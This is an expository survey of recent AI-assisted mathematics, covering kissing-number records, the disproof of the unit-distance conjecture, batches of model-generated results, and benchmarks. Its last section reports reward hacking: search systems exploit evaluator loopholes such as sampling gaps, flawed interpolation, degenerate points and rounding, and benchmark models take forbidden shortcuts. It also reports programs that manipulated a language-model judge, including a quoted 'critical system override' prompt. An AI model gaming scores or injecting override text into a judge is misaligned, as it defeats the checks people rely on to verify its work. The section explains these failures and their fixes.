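The odd-sign idea that Cohn and Li published in November 2024 left room for improvement in dimensions 17 to 21. In dimension 19, it turns the problem into a search for a binary code, here a list of 19-digit strings of zeros and ones in which any two differ in at least five places. A longer list gives more spheres. In *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, Ho (2026) constructed a code of 1,280 strings and raised the record by 256, to 11,948. Ho used ChatGPT while exploring proofs. By October 2026, the record in dimension 19 was 12,460, and others had also improved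 on Cohn and Li's results in dimensions 18 and 21.

### Two more points in dimension 25

PackingStar's record in dimension 25 starts from the 196,560 unit vectors that solve the kissing problem in dimension 24. These vectors all lie at height 0 in the new dimension. PackingStar picked 496 of them whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/4, and replaced each with two copies, one above and one below. This gives 196,560 + 496 = 197,056 points. The first version of the PackingStar paper, from November 2025, labelled that number "conjectured optimal".

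Ten months later it fell to an argument that needs no computer. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, let the height h of the copies vary. The copies of a vector u are then (√(1 − h²)·u, h) and (√(1 − h²)·u, −h). The height has to satisfy two conditions:

- The two copies of one vector have inner product 1 − 2h². This is at most 1/2 when h is at least 1/2.
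- Copies of two different vectors have inner product at most (1 − h²)/4 + h². This is at most 1/2 when h is at most 1/√3, about 0.577.

PackingStar's copies were at height 1/√3, the top of this range. The poles, the two points at height 1 and −1, did not fit, because the inner product of a pole with the copies on its side equals the copies' distance from height 0, which was more than 1/2. Takhanov and Yun lowered the copies to 1/2, and both poles fit. The poles are at right angles to everything at height 0, and the copies also fit with the vectors left there, since those inner products are at most √3/4, about 0.433. The total is 197,058.

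PackingStar had set records in every dimension from 25 to 31. Takhanov and Yun had also run a numerical search that rotated all the lifted points in its arrangements together and looked for gaps. It found room for two more points in each of dimensions 26, 27 and 28, one in dimension 29, and none in dimension 25. Lowering the copies changes the shape of the block, which a rotation cannot do, so the search could not have found this solution. Other modifications added two points in dimension 30 and four in dimension 31.

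The version of their paper with these results is dated 23 September 2026. Two days later, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported an arrangement of 197,580 points in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, which presents the work of Qiushi Engine, a system of cooperating AI agents built at Zhejiang University. The arrangement has 522 more points than Takhanov and Yun's, but Qiushi Engine contributed only one of those extra points. It built on an arrangement of 197,579 points from a public GitHub repository by Alexey Kravatskiy, moving a layer of 552 points without changing the angles between them, which opened a gap for one more. Takhanov and Yun compare their result only with PackingStar's, so they may not have known of Kravatskiy's.

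### Qiushi Engine and dimensions 32 to 39

Yang and colleagues reported records in nineteen dimensions: 25, 27, 32 to 39, 43, 45 and 49 to 55. The gains range from 1 point to 8,736. The team reports that Qiushi Engine did the searching, the mathematical analysis and the computer checks itself. Ten of the nineteen values it beat came from Kravatskiy's repository. In dimension 27, the earlier record of 201,566 came from the contributor Lindow, and Qiushi Engine again added one point.

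The history is easiest to follow in dimension 32, where all the records use a method that Edel, Rains and Sloane published in 1998. Their arrangement has three layers. One has 131,072 vectors and another 1,984, and neither has changed. For the middle layer, one chooses sets of eight coordinates out of the 32 so that no two sets share more than four. Each set contributes 128 vectors, so M sets give

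131,072 + 128·M + 1,984 points.

Raising the record now means finding more sets. Echols (2026), in *New lower bounds for constant-weight codes via seeded bit-swap tabu search*, raised the number of sets from 1,659 to 1,667 with a conventional search that makes small changes and avoids undoing recent ones. Lysenstøen reached 1,671, and Qiushi Engine started its own search from Echols's sets. Lin (2026) then went much further in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*.

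| Date | Sets | Points in dimension 32 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,117 | 276,032 | Edel, Rains and Sloane |
| Before August 2026 | 1,659 | 345,408 | Earlier work |
| August 2026 | 1,667 | 346,432 | Echols |
| By September 2026 | 1,671 | 346,944 | Lysenstøen |
| September 2026 | 1,676 | 347,584 | Yang and colleagues, with Qiushi Engine |
| October 2026 | 1,713 | 352,320 | Lin, with Claude |

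Lin started from Qiushi Engine's 1,676 sets. A local search reached 1,695 within an hour on a laptop but got stuck at 1,696, even on four servers. Lin then deleted most of the collection and rebuilt it. The first attempt kept 622 sets and reached 1,706 in three minutes, and further rounds reached 1,713. The searches for all the dimensions together took about a day and a half on four servers and a laptop.

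Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, proposed the delete-and-rebuild loop, wrote the programs and drafted the paper. Lin chose the problems, directed the work and reviewed the results. The general idea of destroying part of a solution and rebuilding it was already in the optimisation literature in 2000.

In dimension 38, Kravatskiy had an arrangement of 591,612 points that left one region empty. Qiushi Engine placed 144 pairs of opposite points there. Claude then found and proved a simple description of which pairs conflict, which implies that adding compatible pairs one at a time, in any order, always gives at least 751 pairs. In practice, random choices give about 5,300. Qiushi Engine had therefore found a good region but added far fewer points than a very simple method could. Lin's search found 6,855 pairs, for a total of 605,322 points.

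### Dimensions 49 to 61

These records depend on the same step as Takhanov and Yun's, lowering copies of vectors to height 1/2 and adding poles. They start from an arrangement of 52,416,000 vectors in dimension 48. At height 1/2, the copies of two different vectors have inner product at most 1/2 if the originals have inner product at most 1/3, because (3/4)(1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2. A larger set of vectors with pairwise inner products at most 1/3 therefore gives an arrangement with more points in dimension 49.

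Qiushi Engine's collection had 7,077 lines, each a pair of opposite vectors. Kamenetsky enlarged it to 7,193 by repeatedly replacing a few lines with slightly more new ones. Each line adds two points, and there are two poles, so dimension 49 now has 52,416,000 + 2 × 7,193 + 2 = 52,430,388 points.

With more than one extra dimension, there are more directions in which to lift, and each pair of opposite directions gets its own rotated version of the collection. Dimension 61 has 577 such pairs, so one more line in the collection can add as many as 1,154 points. But the versions overlap, and a line that occurs in several of them counts only once, so Kamenetsky also searched for rotations with little overlap. The improvements range from 232 points in dimension 49 to 159,220 in dimension 61. Kamenetsky proposed the problem, the approach and the specific experiments, and an AI agent wrote the code,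 ran the experiments and prepared the manuscript.

### Where the records stand

The table lists the latest values for dimensions whose records have changed since 2022. Some may already be out of date, because new records often appear in code repositories before anyone writes a paper about them.

| Dimension | Lower bound | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 2022 | Ganzhinov |
| 11 | 604 | Spring 2026 | Bianchi and colleagues, EinsteinArena |
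| 12 | 841 | June 2026 | Takhanov and colleagues |
| 14 | 1,932 | 2022 | Ganzhinov |
| 17 | 5,730 | November 2024 | Cohn and Li |
| 18 | 8,358 | By October 2026 | Code repository |
| 19 | 12,460 | By October 2026 | Code repository |
| 20 | 19,448 | November 2024 | Cohn and Li |
| 21 | 31,560 | By October 2026 | Code repository |
| 25 | 197,580 | September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| 26 | 198,552 | September 2026 | Takhanov and Yun |
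| 27 | 201,567 | September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| 28 | 204,522 | September 2026 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 29 | 209,497 | September 2026 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 30 | 220,442 | September 2026 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 31 | 238,354 | September 2026 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 32 | 352,320 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 33 | 370,240 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 34 | 390,980 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 35 | 415,308 | October 2026 | Lin |
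| 36 | 484,760 | September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| 37 | 499,816 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 38 | 605,322 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 39 | 768,916 | October 2026 | Lin |
| 43 | 2,553,792 | September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| 45 | 7,380,090 | September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| 49 | 52,430,388 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 50 | 52,459,164 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 51 | 52,502,324 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
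| 52 | 52,588,576 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 53 | 52,703,384 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 54 | 52,932,310 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 55 | 53,316,308 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 56 | 54,117,390 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 57 | 54,574,792 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 58 | 55,960,474 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 59 | 56,583,474 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
| 60 | 57,573,374 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |
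| 61 | 60,057,914 | November 2026 | Kamenetsky |

### How much room is left

Of the nineteen records that Qiushi Engine set in September, at least fourteen had been beaten by 3 November, less than six weeks later. Bounds that can be beaten so quickly were probably not close to the best possible. The size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much room is left. One extra point in dimension 25 may suggest that the record is near the limit, but it is also what one would expect from a small repair to someone else's arrangement.

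In high dimensions, the proved upper bounds are far above the records. Lin lists upper bounds of 3,162,316 for dimension 32, about nine times the record, and 37,826,766 for dimension 39, about 49 times the record. Much of this gap may be due to weak upper bounds. The limit on the construction itself is more useful. In dimension 32, a counting argument shows that there can be at most 3,540 sets of eight coordinates, so this version of the three-layer method can give at most 586,176 points. That is 66% above the record, though nobody knows whether that many sets exist.

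Some records have not been broken. In dimension 36, hundreds of Lin's searches from different starting points stopped at 2,742 sets, two short of what a new record would need. Lin suggests that a different construction may be necessary, and does not conclude that 2,742 is the maximum. That caution is justified, because PackingStar's arrangement in dimension 25 also seemed final until someone changed the height of its layers. In dimensions 22 and 23, the records still come from John Leech's work in the 1960s, and the recent results do not show whether they are optimal or only harder to improve with current methods.

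### People and machines

Many of the new arrangements contain older ones. Ganzhinov's 1,932 points in dimension 14 are part of Kravatskiy's arrangement in dimension 38, which Qiushi Engine and then Lin extended. Takhanov and Yun started from coordinates that the PackingStar team had published. Kamenetsky used a 604-point arrangement from dimension 11 to build his arrangement in dimension 59. To do the same with the 841-point arrangement from dimension 12, he would have needed its points to come in opposite pairs. They do not, so in dimension 60 he used a smaller arrangement of 756 points.

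This borrowing is possible because people publish coordinates and code along with the number. Because of it, the person named beside a record may not have done most of the work. The records also don't divide cleanly into human and machine ones. Lin and Kamenetsky both chose the problem and left most of the programming to an AI system. Qiushi Engine's team describes its system as autonomous but relied on Kravatskiy's arrangements in several dimensions.

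The records have clearly improved faster since 2025, and AI systems took part in many of the advances. We can't determine from the sequence of records how much of the increase they caused. The revival began before AlphaEvolve, with Ganzhinov in 2022 and Cohn and Li in 2024, and publicity about AI has since drawn more people to the problem. Public repositories have also made it easier to start from the current record. Most failed attempts also go unreported.

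Many of the new records are also in dimensions that few people had studied. Kamenetsky writes that for dimensions 49 to 63, the best published bound until recently was the trivial one, which combines the arrangement from dimension 48 with a small one in the extra dimensions. Almost any serious attempt would have beaten it. Lin's local search follows a method from 2012, so a determined programmer could probably have improved the dimension-32 record years ago. AI assistants may have made such attempts easy enough that someone tried, which would be a real effect, but a different one from finding arrangements that people could not.

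## What reasoning models and research agents have added

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model writes programs and an evaluator checks which ones work. In 2026, general-purpose language models began to find constructions without an evaluator. These reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and they can return a proof along with the construction. The best-documented case is the disproof of a conjecture about distances in the plane.

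### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Finer grids give more. With a spacing of 1/5, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 along the grid lines and eight more at offsets such as (3/5, 4/5), since 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each point has 36 such neighbours, which makes about 18n pairs if the grid is large enough that few points lie near its edge.

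Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C, by refining the grid as n grows. The exponent approaches 1, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, every sufficiently large set has fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs. The best proved upper bound, on the order of n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model constructed an infinite family of point sets in which n points form at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for a fixed δ above 0. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof.

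The construction treats each point (x, y) as the complex number x + iy. The points of Erdős's grid are then Gaussian integers, a + bi with a and b whole, divided by a number such as 5 or 65. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field is what one gets by adding a root of a polynomial, such as i or √2, to the ordinary fractions. The steps are:

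1. Take a number field in which every number corresponds to f different complex numbers. Its integers, divided by a fixed whole number D, form a regular grid in a space with f complex coordinates.
2. Keep the grid points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R.
3. Let U be the set of grid points whose coordinates all have absolute value exactly 1. Adding a member of U to a point whose coordinates are all at most R − 1 in absolute value gives another kept point.
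4. Drop all coordinates except one. Each point becomes a single complex number, which is a point in the plane, and two points that differed by a member of U are now exactly 1 apart.

Erdős's grid is the case f = 1 with D increasing, whereas the model kept D bounded and increased f. The number of points and the size of U then both grow exponentially with f, and if U grows fast enough, the number of pairs stays above n^(1+δ). The proof therefore needs fields of ever higher degree in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into as many factors as possible, because these factors supply the members of U. The root discriminant, a measure of a field's complexity, must also not grow as the degree increases. Number theorists had long known that such fields exist.

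Alon and colleagues work out an explicit example with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians on that paper, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes this as roughly one percent more pairs per doubling of the number of points.

A search like AlphaEvolve's would have had almost no feedback to guide it here. At δ = 0.014, the bound on the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, and no evaluator can count pairs in sets of that size. The original proof also gave no value for δ.

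### How the model found it and who checked it

OpenAI says the model had no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

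Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the argument, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The simplified proof takes only a few pages for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks a somewhat longer argument might have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details. The group also found that the model's argument was more complicated than necessary, since it used many primes where Sawin needed only one. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work.

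Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, yet nobody had found the construction. Bloom points out that most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture. Sawin adds that the obvious generalisation looks like a dead end. Letting the grid grow over any single number field gives only Erdős's old bound, so there is no hint that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found the prospect "very scary". The model's written reasoning, by contrast, consists mostly of attempts at a counterexample. Arul Shankar, who read it, saw that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas until it reached number fields, which it then pursued methodically.

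The nine disagree about how much this shows about the model. Timothy Gowers first thought the conjecture had been proved, and was relieved to learn that it had been disproved, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here, "look for a counterexample", "generalise the grid" and "let the degree grow but keep the primes small" would help an expert a lot. Wood thinks that the same group of experts, given similar time, would have found the counterexample themselves. She may be right, but they would have needed Gowers's first hint, and few people believed there was a counterexample to look for.

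OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the construction, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Under that conjecture, a large set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products.

### OpenAI's ten results and 722 papers

Gowers bet in May that AI would soon produce solutions that are harder to explain away. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports results from an internal version of its Astra model on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000.

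Two of the ten are clearly constructions. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it, and whether every group is sofic had been an open question since 1999. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model constructed a group that is not sofic. The model also constructed infinitely many different groups that share the same von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from a group. This result refutes Alain Connes's conjecture that groups of a certain kind can be recovered from their von Neumann algebras.

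A new lower bound on Ramsey numbers is also related to constructions. Suppose every two of N points are joined by a line in one of k colours. If N is large enough, some triangle must have all its sides in one colour. The bound shows that the N required grows faster than exponentially with k, so there are very large colourings without such a triangle.

The collection also contains results in the opposite direction, including upper bounds on the density of sphere packings and on the size of codes. Some of these bounds concern spherical codes, the family of problems that includes kissing numbers. No single example could prove an upper bound, so these results make it hard to argue that AI systems can only find examples.

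People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The published files contain no unproved steps. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026).

The next release answered part of that. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers from an unreleased model, which it sorted into 372 results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI attributes almost all of them to a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the collection four days later:

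| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Results published | 372 |
| Results that solve the whole problem, by OpenAI's account | 63% |
| Results that solve special cases | 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Average computing cost per result | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

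The 372 results amount to 9% of the problems. That is only a rough success rate, because OpenAI filtered the output by importance before publishing it, as Huxiu's *OpenAI甩出722篇数学论文，奥特曼要让数字家“瘫坐”？* (2026) explains, and because some results settle only part of a problem. Still, the rate is based on a known total number of problems, which most announcements omit.

Constructions are a minority of these results. Besides the 78 counterexamples, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. An algorithm is an explicit object, but a claim about its speed covers inputs of every size, so it needs a proof.

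Checking was uneven. A Lean certificate guarantees the formal statement, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The exception is the collection's best-known theorem, which excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8. Its proof has a Lean version, and human experts have worked through it, "unlike other recent AI proofs", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI did not release the model and published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can check the papers but can't repeat the experiment.

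### The Station

In *The Station*, Chung and Du (2025) introduced a simulated research community of AI agents, also called the Station. Typically six agents, based on models from different companies, work side by side. At each time step, every agent receives an update and responds. Nobody coordinates them. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), they choose their own directions, run experiments, publish papers in an internal literature and build on one another's findings. They also get holidays, when they put their work aside and receive random prompts meant to encourage free thinking.

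In August 2026 the Station's developers reported its results on 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's survey and two further case studies. The agents obtained something new on five problems:

- For finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, they found a new infinite family.
- For the kissing problem in dimension 11, they found new exact arrangements of 604 spheres. These tie the record, since agents on EinsteinArena had reached 604 by 11 April, according to Together AI.
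- For a version of the Kakeya needle problem, where the aim is to make thin shapes pointing in many directions overlap as much as possible, they set a record.
- They set another for sign uncertainty, the inequality that Gideoni and colleagues had reformulated.
- For Erdős's minimum overlap problem, they substantially improved the lower bound.

They also found new infinite families for book Ramsey numbers. A book is a set of triangles that share one side. The problem is to colour the connections between as many points as possible while avoiding books of a given size.

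The minimum overlap result differs in kind from AlphaEvolve's because it is a lower bound, which requires a proof. AlphaEvolve had improved the upper bound, for which one good function is enough. The infinite families also require proofs.

The agents also wrote theorems and analyses explaining why their constructions work, which makes the results easier to extend than those from AlphaEvolve's search mode. The developers released the agents' dialogues, proofs and verification code, which makes the work easier to audit than OpenAI's collections. However, the developers did not run the same models without the community, so it is unclear how much the exchange between agents contributed.

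### HorizonMath and TCSExam

Announced successes are a poor basis for comparing systems, since nobody gives different models the same problems under the same conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, argues that a benchmark avoids this by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every attempt. The HorizonMath benchmark also does this. Ten of its 113 problems have known solutions and are used for calibration, and the rest are unsolved. AI agents with web search compiled a long list of candidate problems from the research literature, and human experts cut it down.

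Wang and colleagues gave nine systems essentially one attempt per problem. A language model also screened the answers for forbidden shortcuts, such as computing an integral numerically when the task asks for an exact formula. The last column counts answers that matched the target number but used a forbidden shortcut.

| System | Calibration (of 10) | Unsolved (of 103) | Rejected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
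| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | not reported |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best score is 13 of 113, or 11.5%. Without the screening, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have appeared to solve 60 problems instead of 10.

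Sol Max answered six unsolved problems, and experts verified all six answers. Four of the problems asked for formulas. In one, the model was given the first few digits of an integral from physics, about 1.77425, and answered Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function. This formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The other two answers improved published bounds. One arranges 128 thin triangles so that they cover less area than the previous best arrangement, and the other concerns Ramsey numbers.

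These scores probably understate what systems could do by late 2026, because none of the nine is an Astra model and the attempts were short. Sol Max wrote about 37,000 tokens per problem, while Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

A newer benchmark, TCSExam, tests agents on 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science, grouped into proofs, algorithms, constructions and open conjectures. *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」* (郑, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra proved 14 of the benchmark's 20 research-level theorems. Kimi K3, which solved none of HorizonMath's unsolved problems, built a graph on 124 vertices with no triangles or four-sided cycles and 630 edges, one more than the reference record.

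TCSExam also varied how much help models received with the theorems. Kimi K3 proved at least three without help, four when it received intermediate steps, and seven when it received an outline of the proof. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the numbers were zero, two and six. So these models could often carry out a proof they could not plan themselves, much as AlphaEvolve did better once people supplied the main idea.

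### Search and reasoning compared

Someone has to write an evaluator before a search can start, so search only works on questions whose answers can be scored. But readers need to take little on trust, because they can check the output directly. For example, a program can check the 630-edge graph by going through its 7,626 pairs of vertices and confirming that joined pairs have no common neighbour and other pairs have at most one.

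A reasoning model can work on a question that has no score, but a person or a proof checker then has to check its argument. Checking the unit-distance disproof took a small group of specialists, and was feasible because the proof was short enough to hold their attention. There are not enough specialists to check 722 papers the same way. Wood warned in May that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

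Some counterexamples can be found without an evaluator and checked without a long argument. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. To confirm a counterexample, a reader can expand the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant, then find two points that the map sends to the same place.

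Reasoning can also turn a claim about all cases into something a program can check. GPT-6 Astra did this on TCSExam with a conjecture about invertible matrices over a number system of five elements. The conjecture says that for every such matrix, some vector with no zero entries still has none after being multiplied by the matrix. Mathematicians had proved it up to dimension 8, but dimension 9 has about 4 × 10⁵⁶ matrices, invertible or not, which is far too many to test. Astra assumed that a counterexample existed, described it by two 10 × 10 tables of whole numbers, and derived 143 equations that cannot all be true.

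Reasoning models still use search, though. To raise the kissing record in dimension 32, Claude wrote a program to look for the 1,713 sets of coordinates rather than deducing them. In the AlphaEvolve survey, Georgiev and colleagues combined the search with separate systems for finding and formalising proofs. Records in packing and coding problems therefore still measure how well a model can set up and improve a search. They are a poor measure of the rest of its mathematical ability, because a system could fail to improve the kissing record in dimension 11 and still disprove a famous conjecture.

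## Leaky scoring, rounding errors and mistaken claims of novelty

HorizonMath's screening caught the forbidden shortcuts, but mistakes in the evaluator itself can be harder to spot. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve, where the system exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest. If exploiting a flaw in the evaluator earns more points than finding a better construction, the programs that exploit the flaw survive.

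### Gaps between sample points

Many problems require a function that is never negative. No program can test infinitely many points one by one, so evaluators often test a grid of points and assume the function is not negative between them.

Suppose f(x) must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, but the evaluator tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The candidates have the form f(x) = (x − a)² − c, with a between 0 and 1, and a larger c scores higher. Since f(a) = −c, the best valid choice is c = 0. But f passes the test whenever c is at most the square of the distance from a to the nearest tested point. With a = 0.45 and c = 0.0025, f passes because it is 0 at x = 0.4 and x = 0.5 and positive at the other nine tested points, but it is negative everywhere between 0.4 and 0.5.

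A function picked for other reasons would rarely hit this gap so exactly, but an optimiser will, because moving towards it raises the score. The largest c that passes is 0.0001 when a is 0.41 and 0.0004 when a is 0.42. The score keeps rising until the dip lies halfway between two grid points, where the evaluator is least able to detect it.

With 1,001 grid points, c can gain at most 0.00000025. But a finer grid helps only if the candidates are smooth. For example, however large A is, the function 1 − A·sin²(1000πx) equals 1 at all 1,001 points and 1 − A halfway between them.

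In the team's first experiment, AlphaEvolve similarly exploited errors in numerical integration. It always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size, a restriction that worked well on their other problems of this type.

Another repair is to add a safety margin. If the slope of f is never steeper than L and the grid points are a distance h apart, every point is within h/2 of a grid point, so f can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest one. An evaluator that requires f ≥ Lh/2 at every grid point therefore accepts only functions that are never negative. In the example above, L is 2, so the margin is 0.1 with 11 points and 0.001 with 1,001. However, the evaluator also rejects some valid functions. Tao (2025), in the blog post *math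 discovery at scale*, recommends conservative scoring of this kind, which uses the worst case whenever a measurement is uncertain.

Strict evaluators can also be slow. For the uncertainty inequality, where the score depends on the last place a function changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator that they describe as leaky and a slower one that calculates with fractions. For a problem about polynomials with coefficients 1 and −1, they tested each polynomial at a limited number of points during the search, then tested the final ones at more points. Leaving the fuller test until the end keeps the search fast, but if the first evaluator is too lenient, the whole search may be wasted on invalid candidates.

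### A score better than the optimum

An evaluator can also combine valid results incorrectly. One AlphaEvolve problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can have when a given share of its pairs of vertices are joined. If the vertices are split into two equal groups, and each vertex is joined to all the vertices in the other group and none in its own, half the pairs are joined and there are no triangles. With three equal groups joined in the same way, two thirds of the pairs are joined and 2/9 of all triples form triangles.

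AlphaEvolve had to find 100 graphs that together trace the curve of the smallest possible triangle share. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true curve bulges upwards between points like the two above. Halfway between them, where 7/12 of the pairs are joined, the straight line gives a triangle share of 1/9, or about 0.111, while the true minimum is about 0.119, so no large graph comes close to the line there.

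AlphaEvolve found graphs for which the straight lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, giving it a score better than the true optimum. The graphs were all valid, but the curve the evaluator drew through them was wrong. The team replaced the straight lines with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. These bounds hold for every graph because removing connections never adds triangles, and adding connections raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the share of joined pairs. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

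The team spotted the error because Alexander Razborov had already solved the problem, so they knew which scores were impossible. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record would have looked like a discovery. The documented cases therefore probably over-represent flaws that produced absurd results or occurred on problems with known answers.

### Degenerate objects and gullible judges

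Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To look for a counterexample, the AlphaEvolve team first counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve quickly put many vertices in almost the same place, so that their distances from any other vertex counted as equal. The team then divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which penalises placing vertices close together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

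The team closed other loopholes in advance. When AlphaEvolve searched for infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, the team required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, because numerical errors far away might otherwise have let almost parallel cylinders count as touching. In the search for sets of points that avoid certain convex polygons, the evaluator rejected any set with three points almost on a line.

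The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program describes the motion as a list of positions, and a shape that fits at every listed position may still hit a wall while moving from one to the next. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, AlphaEvolve's sofa had a guaranteed volume of 1.81. The team estimated its actual volume at 1.84, so the strict score understated it by less than 2%. The guaranteed volume also exceeds the 1.77 they estimated for the better of two earlier designs.

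Using a language model in the evaluator adds another weakness. In one experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could send simple questions to a cheap language model that had access to the function but was instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve eventually found questions that made the model include the formula in its reply, and the best programs extracted it as quickly as possible. Restricting the replies to "yes" and "no" stopped this, but the cheap model still got many answers wrong. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes a question that got a perfect score in a related logic puzzle. It began with an announcement of "a critical system override" and included an order to tell the truth.

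### How an overlap passes as a touch

An evaluator can test the right condition and still get the wrong answer because of rounding. In the kissing problem, the inner product of any two distinct unit vectors in the arrangement must be at most 1/2. Take x = (1, 0), and let y be the unit vector with first coordinate 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁷ and positive second coordinate. Their inner product is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁷, so the corresponding spheres overlap, but double-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1/2 and the evaluator accepts the pair.

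Most programs use double-precision numbers, which have 53 binary digits. The next one above 1/2 is about 1/2 + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the computer stores the first coordinate of y as exactly 0.5. It then calculates the inner product as 0.5, and the overlapping pair passes.

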